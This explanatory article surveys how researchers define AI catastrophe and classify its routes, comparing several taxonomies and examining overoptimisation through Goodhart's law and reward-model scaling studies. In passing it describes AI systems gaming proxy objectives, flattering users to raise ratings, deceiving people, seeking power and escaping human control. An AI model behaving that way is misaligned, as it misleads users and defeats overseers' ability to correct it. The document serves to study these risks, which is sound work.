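# How experts classify and rank the main routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe

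## What counts as a catastrophe, and what a category of risk is

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause at least hundreds of thousands to millions of deaths, or a loss of comparable size. Researchers sort the dangers into a small number of routes, or causal paths from an AI system or its use to large-scale harm. Four come up most often: a system pursues a flawed objective too far, people use AI as a weapon, building and running AI damages the natural environment, or AI disrupts the institutions on which societies depend. Researchers disagree about how likely each route is, partly because they define "catastrophe" differently. Two people who both predict an "AI catastrophe" may have in mind events that differ in size by a factor of several hundred.

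Public debate uses even looser terms. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a doomsday. Some people use it to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. One person's 10% and another's 20% are therefore hard to compare until both have said what they are estimating.

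### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe breakdown of the world's social and political order. Existential risk is narrower. The research review *Extinction of the human species* adopts philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers threats that intelligent life that began on Earth will go extinct prematurely or that its potential will be permanently and drastically destroyed.

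An existential catastrophe is one from which the world never recovers. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). It was a catastrophe, but not an existential one, because the world recovered. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who live afterwards have bad lives.

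Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, considers whether extinction alone would work as a definition, and adds two qualifications. The extinction has to be premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species that was just as intelligent and just as capable of wellbeing. Even with these qualifications, the definition leaves out outcomes that worry researchers about as much, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent dictatorship, or a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves therefore proposes counting any event that is roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only for readers who think premature extinction would be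 enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that, either because they do not think the absence of future people harms anyone or because of what humans do to other animals, and Greaves accepts that they would need a different standard.

It is also hard to know whether a loss is permanent. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI and seems secure. An observer writing a year later cannot know that it will last, and if it falls after a decade, it was never an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires an actual, lasting loss. Greaves therefore explores definitions based on the loss expected at the time. Unlike counting a million deaths, calling an event existential requires a forecast about the far future under either kind of definition.

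Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three existential endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it. People could be permanently disempowered yet remain alive and even prosperous, so existential risk is a subset of catastrophic risk only if "harm" includes losses other than death.

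### Where researchers draw the line

Two large forecasting exercises show how far the thresholds vary. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its report was published in 2023.

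| Source | What counts as a catastrophe | Time limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or an equivalent in other kinds of harm | None in the severity scale; forecasts cover five years |
| Chin | Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | None |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible | None |
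| The tournament | More than 10% of the world's population killed | Five years |

A pandemic that killed two million people would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study, a doubtful case for Chin, and far below the tournament's threshold of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths. A computer attack that killed nobody but cost 150 billion dollars would count in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. The 1918 influenza would not meet the tournament's threshold either, because even the highest estimate of deaths is less than 6% of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive. Grey and Segerie can still use it as an example of a catastrophe because their threshold of a tenth counts everyone affected, not only those killed.

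The tournament's five-year limit matters as much as its percentage threshold. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, and it is doubtful that anything in recorded history would qualify. A rule like this suits nuclear war and engineered disease better than slow processes. Environmental damage or a gradual loss of human influence could ruin far more lives in total without ever meeting the test.

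Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at 10 billion dollars. They raised it to 100 billion after pilot testing, because some of the risks on their list already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, since the level below ends at 10 billion and a loss of 50 billion fits no level. Even the higher threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of one million deaths, and treating the two as equivalent implies a value of 100,000 dollars per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

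Others have set the financial threshold elsewhere. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wanted to place scenarios in which people lose control of AI on a single scale of economic damage. For the lower boundary, they used a United States government threshold for an event of national importance, 1 billion dollars in losses, or about 1.4 billion after inflation. For the upper boundary, existential catastrophe, they found no numerical definition in the literature, so they used their own judgement and set it near 550 trillion dollars, their estimate of the cost of human extinction.

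The choice of threshold can determine which risks count as catastrophic, and it also affects their estimated probabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the wording of their scale could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. They also say that the tournament's probabilities were lower than theirs partly because its threshold was 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. The same caution applies to estimates of existential hazards other than AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on these hazards, points out that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others estimate the chance of a global catastrophe or a collapse, and some leave the severity unspecified.

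### Hazard, event, harm, route and risk factor

Safety engineers distinguish a danger from the damage it may do, and Chin applies their terms to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An event is something that happens, or a change in circumstances. The consequence, or harm, is what the event does to people and the things they value.

For example, if an AI model has extensive knowledge of biology, that capability is the hazard, although it also helps medical research and may never hurt anyone. The event is the release of a biological agent, and the harm is the injury and death that follow. The route is the whole sequence in which a developer builds and deploys a biological design tool, a malicious person uses it to help design and produce an agent and then releases it, and the disease spreads. Protective measures can act early in this sequence, by limiting what the model can do, or late,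 by making an outbreak less deadly.

Events of the same kind can cause very different amounts of harm. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States, and five people died. Chin treats the attack as a precedent for biological risk from AI, but its death toll was far below the Delphi study's threshold of one million. Proof that a model would help someone prepare such an attack is evidence about only the first part of the route to a catastrophe, not about whether the attack would succeed or how many people it would kill.

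A risk factor is a condition that makes one or more routes to catastrophe more likely without being a harm itself. For example, the developer of the biology model may cut its safety tests short because it fears that a rival will release a similar product first. The race between the two firms injures nobody by itself, but it makes a dangerous tool more likely to reach a dangerous person. Grey and Segerie call such conditions "risk amplifiers", including competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. Accidents fit slightly awkwardly in that group, since engineers use the word for an event rather than a condition.

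These terms fit sudden disasters better than slow ones. For environmental risk, Chin names energy-hungry data centres as the hazard, growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event and environmental damage as the consequence. But Chin concedes that the harm builds up continuously, with no single event setting it off. For international tension over AI, Chin writes under "event" that almost anything could be the trigger.

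The path to an existential outcome is longer, and Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into steps: a hazardous process involving AI has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails. Some steps may coincide, and permanent disempowerment could happen without an acute disaster if people slowly transferred authority to machines and could no longer reverse it. Each step needs its own argument. Even a severe financial collapse or regional war would not necessarily kill every human population, because people live in many places under different conditions and some could adapt. Much of the dispute over extinction from AI concerns the last steps, for which there is the least historical evidence.

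### Causes, means and outcomes on one list

A category of risk can be a cause (a development race), a means (a cyberattack) or an outcome (mass unemployment), and many published lists mix them. The 24 risks in the Delphi study include competition between developers and the failure of governance, which are conditions that make other harms more likely. They also include weapons and cyberattacks, which are means, environmental harm, which is an outcome, and "dangerous capabilities", which are a hazard. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Because one disaster may appear in several entries, we cannot simply add up their probabilities. Experts may also rank a cause highly because they fear the outcomes listed beside it.

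Experts have no standard list of these risks. Axios reports two broad paths that worry experts, weaponisation and loss of control. Grey and Segerie divide the risks into three groups by cause and call their scheme one of many. Chin works with six risks and calls the existing ways of selecting and grouping risks fairly subjective. The 24 entries in the Delphi study come from a review that gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The four routes described here are also a convenient selection.

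Overoptimisation occurs when a system pursues a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, so far that further gains on it make the real outcome worse. The catastrophic risk is that a capable system could keep doing this after people can no longer correct or stop it.

Weaponisation is the deliberate use of AI to build, improve or deploy means of attack, such as pathogens, malicious software or autonomous weapons. The danger comes from the aims of the person or state using the system, which may work exactly as its designers intended.

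Ecological harm is damage to the natural systems people depend on, caused by building, running or using AI. It falls largely on third parties; for example, emissions from a data centre's power supply add to global warming.

Societal disruption covers concentration of power, mass unemployment, the decay of shared knowledge and the gradual loss of human influence over institutions. Many separate decisions to adopt AI can together cause it, even if no system is faulty and no user is malicious.

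This list also mixes different kinds of category. Overoptimisation is a cause, weaponisation is a means, and the other two are outcomes. If a state used AI to shut down a rival's power grid and the rival's government fell, the episode would fit under both weaponisation and societal disruption, the first for the means used and the second for the result.

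## The main classification schemes and what each divides by

A classification that divides by a single principle avoids some of this mixing. Researchers have sorted AI risks by intention, who is accountable, mechanism, or what governments need to compare. Each scheme classifies the same disaster differently, and a route that forms one category in one scheme may be split into three in another. A scheme has a gap if some harm fits none of its categories, and it double-counts if one harm fits several.

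### Intent: misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 most writers on AI policy divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define misuse as the unethical use of AI. The clearest cases involve malicious motives, such as a bomber fitting explosives to a self-navigating drone. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads its surroundings.

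Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both ideas draw attention to the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then focus on rules for users and engineers and on punishing culprits, and miss earlier chances to prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, in which they examine how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions.

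Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI systems were involved in it.

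We can tell the perspectives apart by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had acted differently. If changing a malicious person's motives or access would have greatly reduced the risk, misuse is the useful description. If a more careful or competent engineer would have greatly reduced it, it is an accident. If the risk would have stayed about the same whoever was in the job, the cause is structural. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that testing a model reveals less about structural risks, because they depend so heavily on factors outside the model.

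Many real cases pass more than one of these tests. For example, the death of a person hit by a self-driving Uber car in early 2018 was an accident that also had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

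Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, so this overlap is not a problem for them. It becomes a problem when later writers treat structure as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the category could be defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague. Its contents also vary from author to author. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a category called "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", which covers slow changes in employment, education and social cognition rather than missiles and submarines.

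Negligence is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. A company that releases a system it knows it has not tested properly does not intend harm, so the release is not misuse in the ordinary sense. But "accident" suggests to many people that nobody was at fault. Commenters on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagreed about this. One understood its author to believe that negligence might account for much of the existential risk, perhaps most of it, and placed such cases between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that people can call a product failure an accident and still blame the company, as they do with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes.

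### Four causes of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also divides risks by cause, but it uses four categories and covers only large-scale harm.

- Malicious use is the intentional cause: individuals or groups use AI to do widespread damage.
- An AI race is the structural cause: competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
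- Organisational risks are accidental. They arise from complicated technology and weak safety practices, as at Chernobyl and in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
- Rogue AIs are the internal cause, in which people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the race an "environmental/structural" cause, but by "environmental" they mean the competitive surroundings and not the natural world.

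The scheme is useful because each cause has its own remedies, and a regulator who treated all four as one problem would probably choose the wrong remedy for some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. They suggest addressing the AI race through safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, and organisational risks through audits and strong information security. Rogue AIs mostly call for technical research.

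The categories still overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism under malicious use but autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race, because they see military competition as the driving force behind those two. They therefore split weaponisation between two categories according to who does it and why. They also put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, although the result would be a rogue AI. If thieves stole a model from a lab with poor security, that would be an organisational failure followed by malicious use. Negligence fits naturally under organisational risks, yet the malicious use category includes a reckless but well-meaning research team that publishes a biology model others could turn into a weapon.

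### Accountability: a decision tree

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) wanted a scheme without gaps. They used fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts from a disaster and divides its possible causes with a series of questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, so do the final categories. Critch and Russell start from any society-scale harm from AI and ask about the people who created the technology.

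1. Did a single unified group, such as a company or an army, create it? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was *bigger than expected*.
3. If they did, did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the effect was *worse than expected*.
4. If they expected the risk, did they intend harm? If not, the type is *wilful indifference*.
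5. If they intended harm, were they acting for a state? The answer separates *criminal weaponisation* from *state weaponisation*.

Critch and Russell concede that a scheme can cover every risk and still be useless, as it would if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where new risks may appear and which policies might work. It also draws attention to harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people reversed the damage.

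Three of their invented stories show how the tree classifies overoptimisation. In the first, a company sells software that helps governments negotiate, and the software learns to increase user engagement, a proxy for good performance. It keeps settling small disputes, which pleases the staff involved, while the agreements between their governments become too complex to manage without the software. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. In the second, a company's automated testing system learns to gain users by leading them to create problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Employees object, but the company continues because the strategy is profitable. In the third, thousands of automated companies trade among themselves in pursuit of profit, size and market share, until they have used up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

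In each story, the problem is a measure that no longer matches what people want. Critch and Russell nonetheless put the negotiation software under "worse than expected", the testing system under "wilful indifference" and the automated companies under "diffusion of responsibility". The first two types differ mainly in what the company knew. If the makers of the negotiation software had discovered the damage and kept selling, the same software would have come under "wilful indifference". This distinction is reasonable for a court assigning blame, but less helpful to an engineer trying to fix the objective. It also requires evidence about what people knew, which may be hard to get. In the story of the testing system, an outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret how the system works. The stories illustrate the types and are not evidence that any of these outcomes is likely.

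The tree's types can also overlap, because its questions are about creators and someone else may do the damage. In Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponisation, someone adapts an algorithm for delivery drones so that the drones carry explosives. The original programmers intended no harm, and the examples under "bigger than expected" include "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". The attack therefore fits either type, depending on whether we count the programmers or the attacker as the creator.

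### Mechanism: eight hazards

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), written for machine-learning researchers, lists eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk. This early list divides risks by how a failure happens, whoever is to blame, and includes both weaponisation and what the paper calls proxy misspecification, the faulty objective that leads to overoptimisation.

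Emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking also concern the behaviour of AI systems. Emergent functionality means that a system has abilities or goals its designers did not anticipate. A system might deceive people because deception is an efficient way to win their approval, and it might seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

The remaining hazards affect society more broadly. Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill and self-government as people delegate more work to machines. Eroded epistemics is a decline in people's ability to reason together, caused by a flood of misinformation or by highly persuasive AI. Value lock-in occurs when powerful AI makes one group's values permanent, for example through surveillance and censorship.

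Hendrycks and Mazeika place these hazards within a simple equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs in the risk equation mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In AI, research on alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and work on robustness reduces vulnerability. Another version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, which would make the risk unlimited. A list of mechanisms covers only the hazard, and two countries facing the same hazard could have very different risks if their exposure,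 vulnerability or ability to cope differed.

The list may be incomplete, because Hendrycks and Mazeika collected ideas already common in discussions of existential risk rather than deriving them from a principle. Some of the eight are also hard to tell apart. Under emergent functionality, they describe an agent that breaks a long-term goal into smaller ones and pursues one of these at the expense of the original goal, which is close to optimising a faulty proxy. Their example of deception is Volkswagen, which programmed engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring, but this is equally an example of a company optimising a test score instead of clean air.

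### Policy use: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Governments need categories they can discuss with one another, even if the edges are rough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, work under a mandate that governments gave at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They summarise evidence for policymakers and make no specific policy recommendations. They use three categories:

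- Malicious use, which they sometimes call "misuse", covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Grey and Segerie similarly distinguish misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They split systemic risks into decisive ones and accumulative ones, which build up gradually.

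Bengio and colleagues state that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". For example, they discuss manipulation under malicious use but note that some of the harm, such as growing dependence on AI, is unintended, and they give autonomous weapons no separate section. The word "systemic" is also ambiguous, because the European Union's AI Act applies it to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause. A biological attack aided by such a model could therefore count as a systemic risk under the Act and as malicious use in the report.

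The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed environmental effects among the systemic risks. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped environmental impacts along with bias, privacy and copyright. They explain this as a matter of scope and leave the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The omission is therefore not evidence that the case for environmental damage became weaker. They still discuss AI's rising demand for electricity as a possible limit on the growth of computing power.

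### The MIT AI Risk Repository

With so many schemes, researchers may use one word for different dangers or different words for the same one. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to people's freedom from government surveillance. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the schemes together. The Delphi study drew its 24 risks from their review, which was led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published in the journal *Patterns*.

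They searched the database Scopus and several collections of preprints, followed references and citations, and asked experts for suggestions. They found 17,288 separate articles and screened 7,945 titles and abstracts with machine-learning software, stopping when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 articles in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. All but five appeared after 2020, and only 25 were peer-reviewed journal articles.

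The team extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these 74 documents. The same danger can appear many times, so if ten frameworks mention biological weapons, the database has at least ten entries for them. Some entries are also not catastrophic, because Slattery and colleagues define risk as the possibility of any unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. Their examples range from plagiarism to pandemics.

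To sort the entries, they started with existing taxonomies and revised them until the categories fitted the material. The result was two separate classifications. The first, the causal taxonomy, records three facts about each entry:

- Entity: a human causes the risk, an AI system causes it, or the source is their interaction or is unclear.
- Intent: the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or the framework does not specify.
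- Timing: the risk arises before deployment, after it, or at both stages or an unstated time.

A terrorist's use of a public chatbot to plan an attack would count as human, intentional and post-deployment. Carbon emissions from training a model might count as human, unintentional and pre-deployment, while emissions from running it would be post-deployment.

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the entries this way. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed the remaining fifth as mixed or unclear. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Of the risks, 62% arose after deployment and 13% before it.

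These figures describe what people have written about AI risk, and are weak evidence of how often each cause would operate in practice. A popular danger gets a larger share because more authors repeat it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share (given here as 37%) through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. That seems too quick, because the shares measure neither harm nor probability. They acknowledge the problem for timing, saying that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that their review does not contain.

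The second classification, the domain taxonomy, sorts 1,506 of the entries by type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems and their weaknesses |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
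| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and poorer jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
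| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% covered multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would therefore miss about two-thirds of the subdomains. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since a framework for language models does not need to cover every danger from robots.

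The subdomains differ in breadth. Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons share one entry, while societal disruption is spread across at least six. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the subdomains also overlap, and the Delphi study has the same overlap because it uses their list. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, counts as a failure of AI goals even though the designers may have introduced it by mistake. The causal taxonomy assigns each risk exactly one entity, so a coder has to decide whether the designer or the system is the cause.

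The repository has other limits. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people extract and code every entry independently, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. They considered only English-language documents. They recorded no likelihoods, severities or interactions between risks, so readers can use the repository to see that many lists include a risk, but not to judge how highly it should rank. Their timing categories fit modern practice poorly, because developers often retrain and update a model after release.

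### Where the four routes fall

The table below shows where the four routes fall in each scheme. If a scheme does not name a route, the entry gives the closest match or marks the route as absent.

| Scheme | Overoptimisation | Weaponisation | Ecological harm | Societal disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Misuse; structure, for military pressures | Not named; would fit structure | Structure |
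| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Malicious use; AI race | Absent | AI race; malicious use, for propaganda and surveillance |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility; worse than expected; wilful indifference | Criminal and state weaponisation | Wilful indifference; diffusion of responsibility | Any of the four types without intent to harm |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Proxy misspecification | Weaponisation | Absent | Enfeeblement; eroded epistemics; value lock-in |
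| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment | Misuse | No heading | Systemic risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions (nearest fit) | Malicious use | Dropped in 2026; a systemic risk in 2025 | Systemic risks; malicious use, for manipulation |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI goals that conflict with human ones | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Environmental harm | Spread over several domains |

Weaponisation is the easiest route to find in these schemes, because a human intention to attack shows up whichever principle a scheme divides by, with few exceptions. Ecological harm is the route that most often disappears, partly because it is an outcome and several of the schemes sort by cause. Critch and Russell, for example, use their story of the automated companies to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, although people in the story may die out because the companies have exhausted the natural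 resources that people need. They do name pollution and resource depletion under wilful indifference, as side effects that a company accepts in its pursuit of profit.

Lists that focus on existential risk may also omit ecological harm because their authors doubt that data centres could do damage on that scale. But the omission alone gives no reason for excluding the route, and it doesn't show whether they considered the route and rejected it.

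Even the MIT repository doesn't show clearly how often frameworks include ecological harm. More than three-quarters of its frameworks cover the domain "Socioeconomic and environmental harm", but a framework that mentions only inequality would count. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about a single category of risk. That rule leaves out specialist work such as *Expert Assessment* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy for AI's systemic environmental risks alone. The paper covers both the electricity and materials that AI consumes and the effects of using AI to change industrial processes and behaviour.

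## Overoptimisation: how pursuing a proxy objective goes wrong

Developers cannot write down everything people want from an AI system, so they train it on a proxy objective. For example, a company may train a chatbot on users' ratings because it cannot directly measure whether the answers help. At first, ratings and answers tend to improve together. Overoptimisation begins when the chatbot keeps raising its ratings, perhaps by flattering users, while its answers get worse. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme form of this "proxy gaming".

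The idea comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't explain why the measure fails or how bad the result will be.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

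Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing the option with the best score also selects for errors in the score. A firm that hires the applicant with the best interview will usually get someone good, but less good than the interview suggested.
- Extremal: an extreme score occurs under conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. In winds beyond its design limit, a gauge may read too low, so its readings no longer predict storm damage.
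- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters students' marks raises the marks but teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental, because every inexact measure has it. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law. The law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, while this effect may be just the ordinary error of an imperfect measure. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for catastrophic risk because further optimisation makes things worse only when a stronger mechanism is at work. With the regressional effect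 alone, the firm in the example still did well to hire the applicant with the best interview.

### The measured curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimise a language model for a proxy before the true outcome declines. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, and these scores are the proxy.

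Checking the true outcome would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and use the gold model to measure how good the results really were.

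They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot step by step. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot stays the same but writes n answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score is used.

They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the system's behaviour has moved from that of the starting model. For each answer the optimised system gives, we divide its probability under that system by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two systems behave identically, and it grows as the optimised system favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given.

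Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed this formula:

True reward = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors in the proxy offset that gain. Both depend on the proxy. As a simple example, suppose a = 1, b = 0.25 and the proxy score equals d.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Proxy score | True reward |
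|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this invented case, the true reward peaks at d = 2. By d = 4 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the starting model's, and further optimisation would make them worse. Someone watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout. Most of the benefit comes early, since choosing among six answers already brings three-quarters of the possible gain.

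Gao and colleagues found their formula by trying different curves, so it describes the data without explaining them. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d), fitted better. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation.

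Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance from the starting model, although we might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and both are small by current standards.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal mechanism, because ordinary noise cannot explain it. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus random error that follows a bell curve and varies as much as the true reward does. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true reward on average, so optimisation still raises the true reward. An example of the extremal mechanism is that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial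 mechanism, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warn that the formula may break down for models that can.

Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods that use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. The study used the judgements of the language model GPT-4 as a stand-in for true quality.

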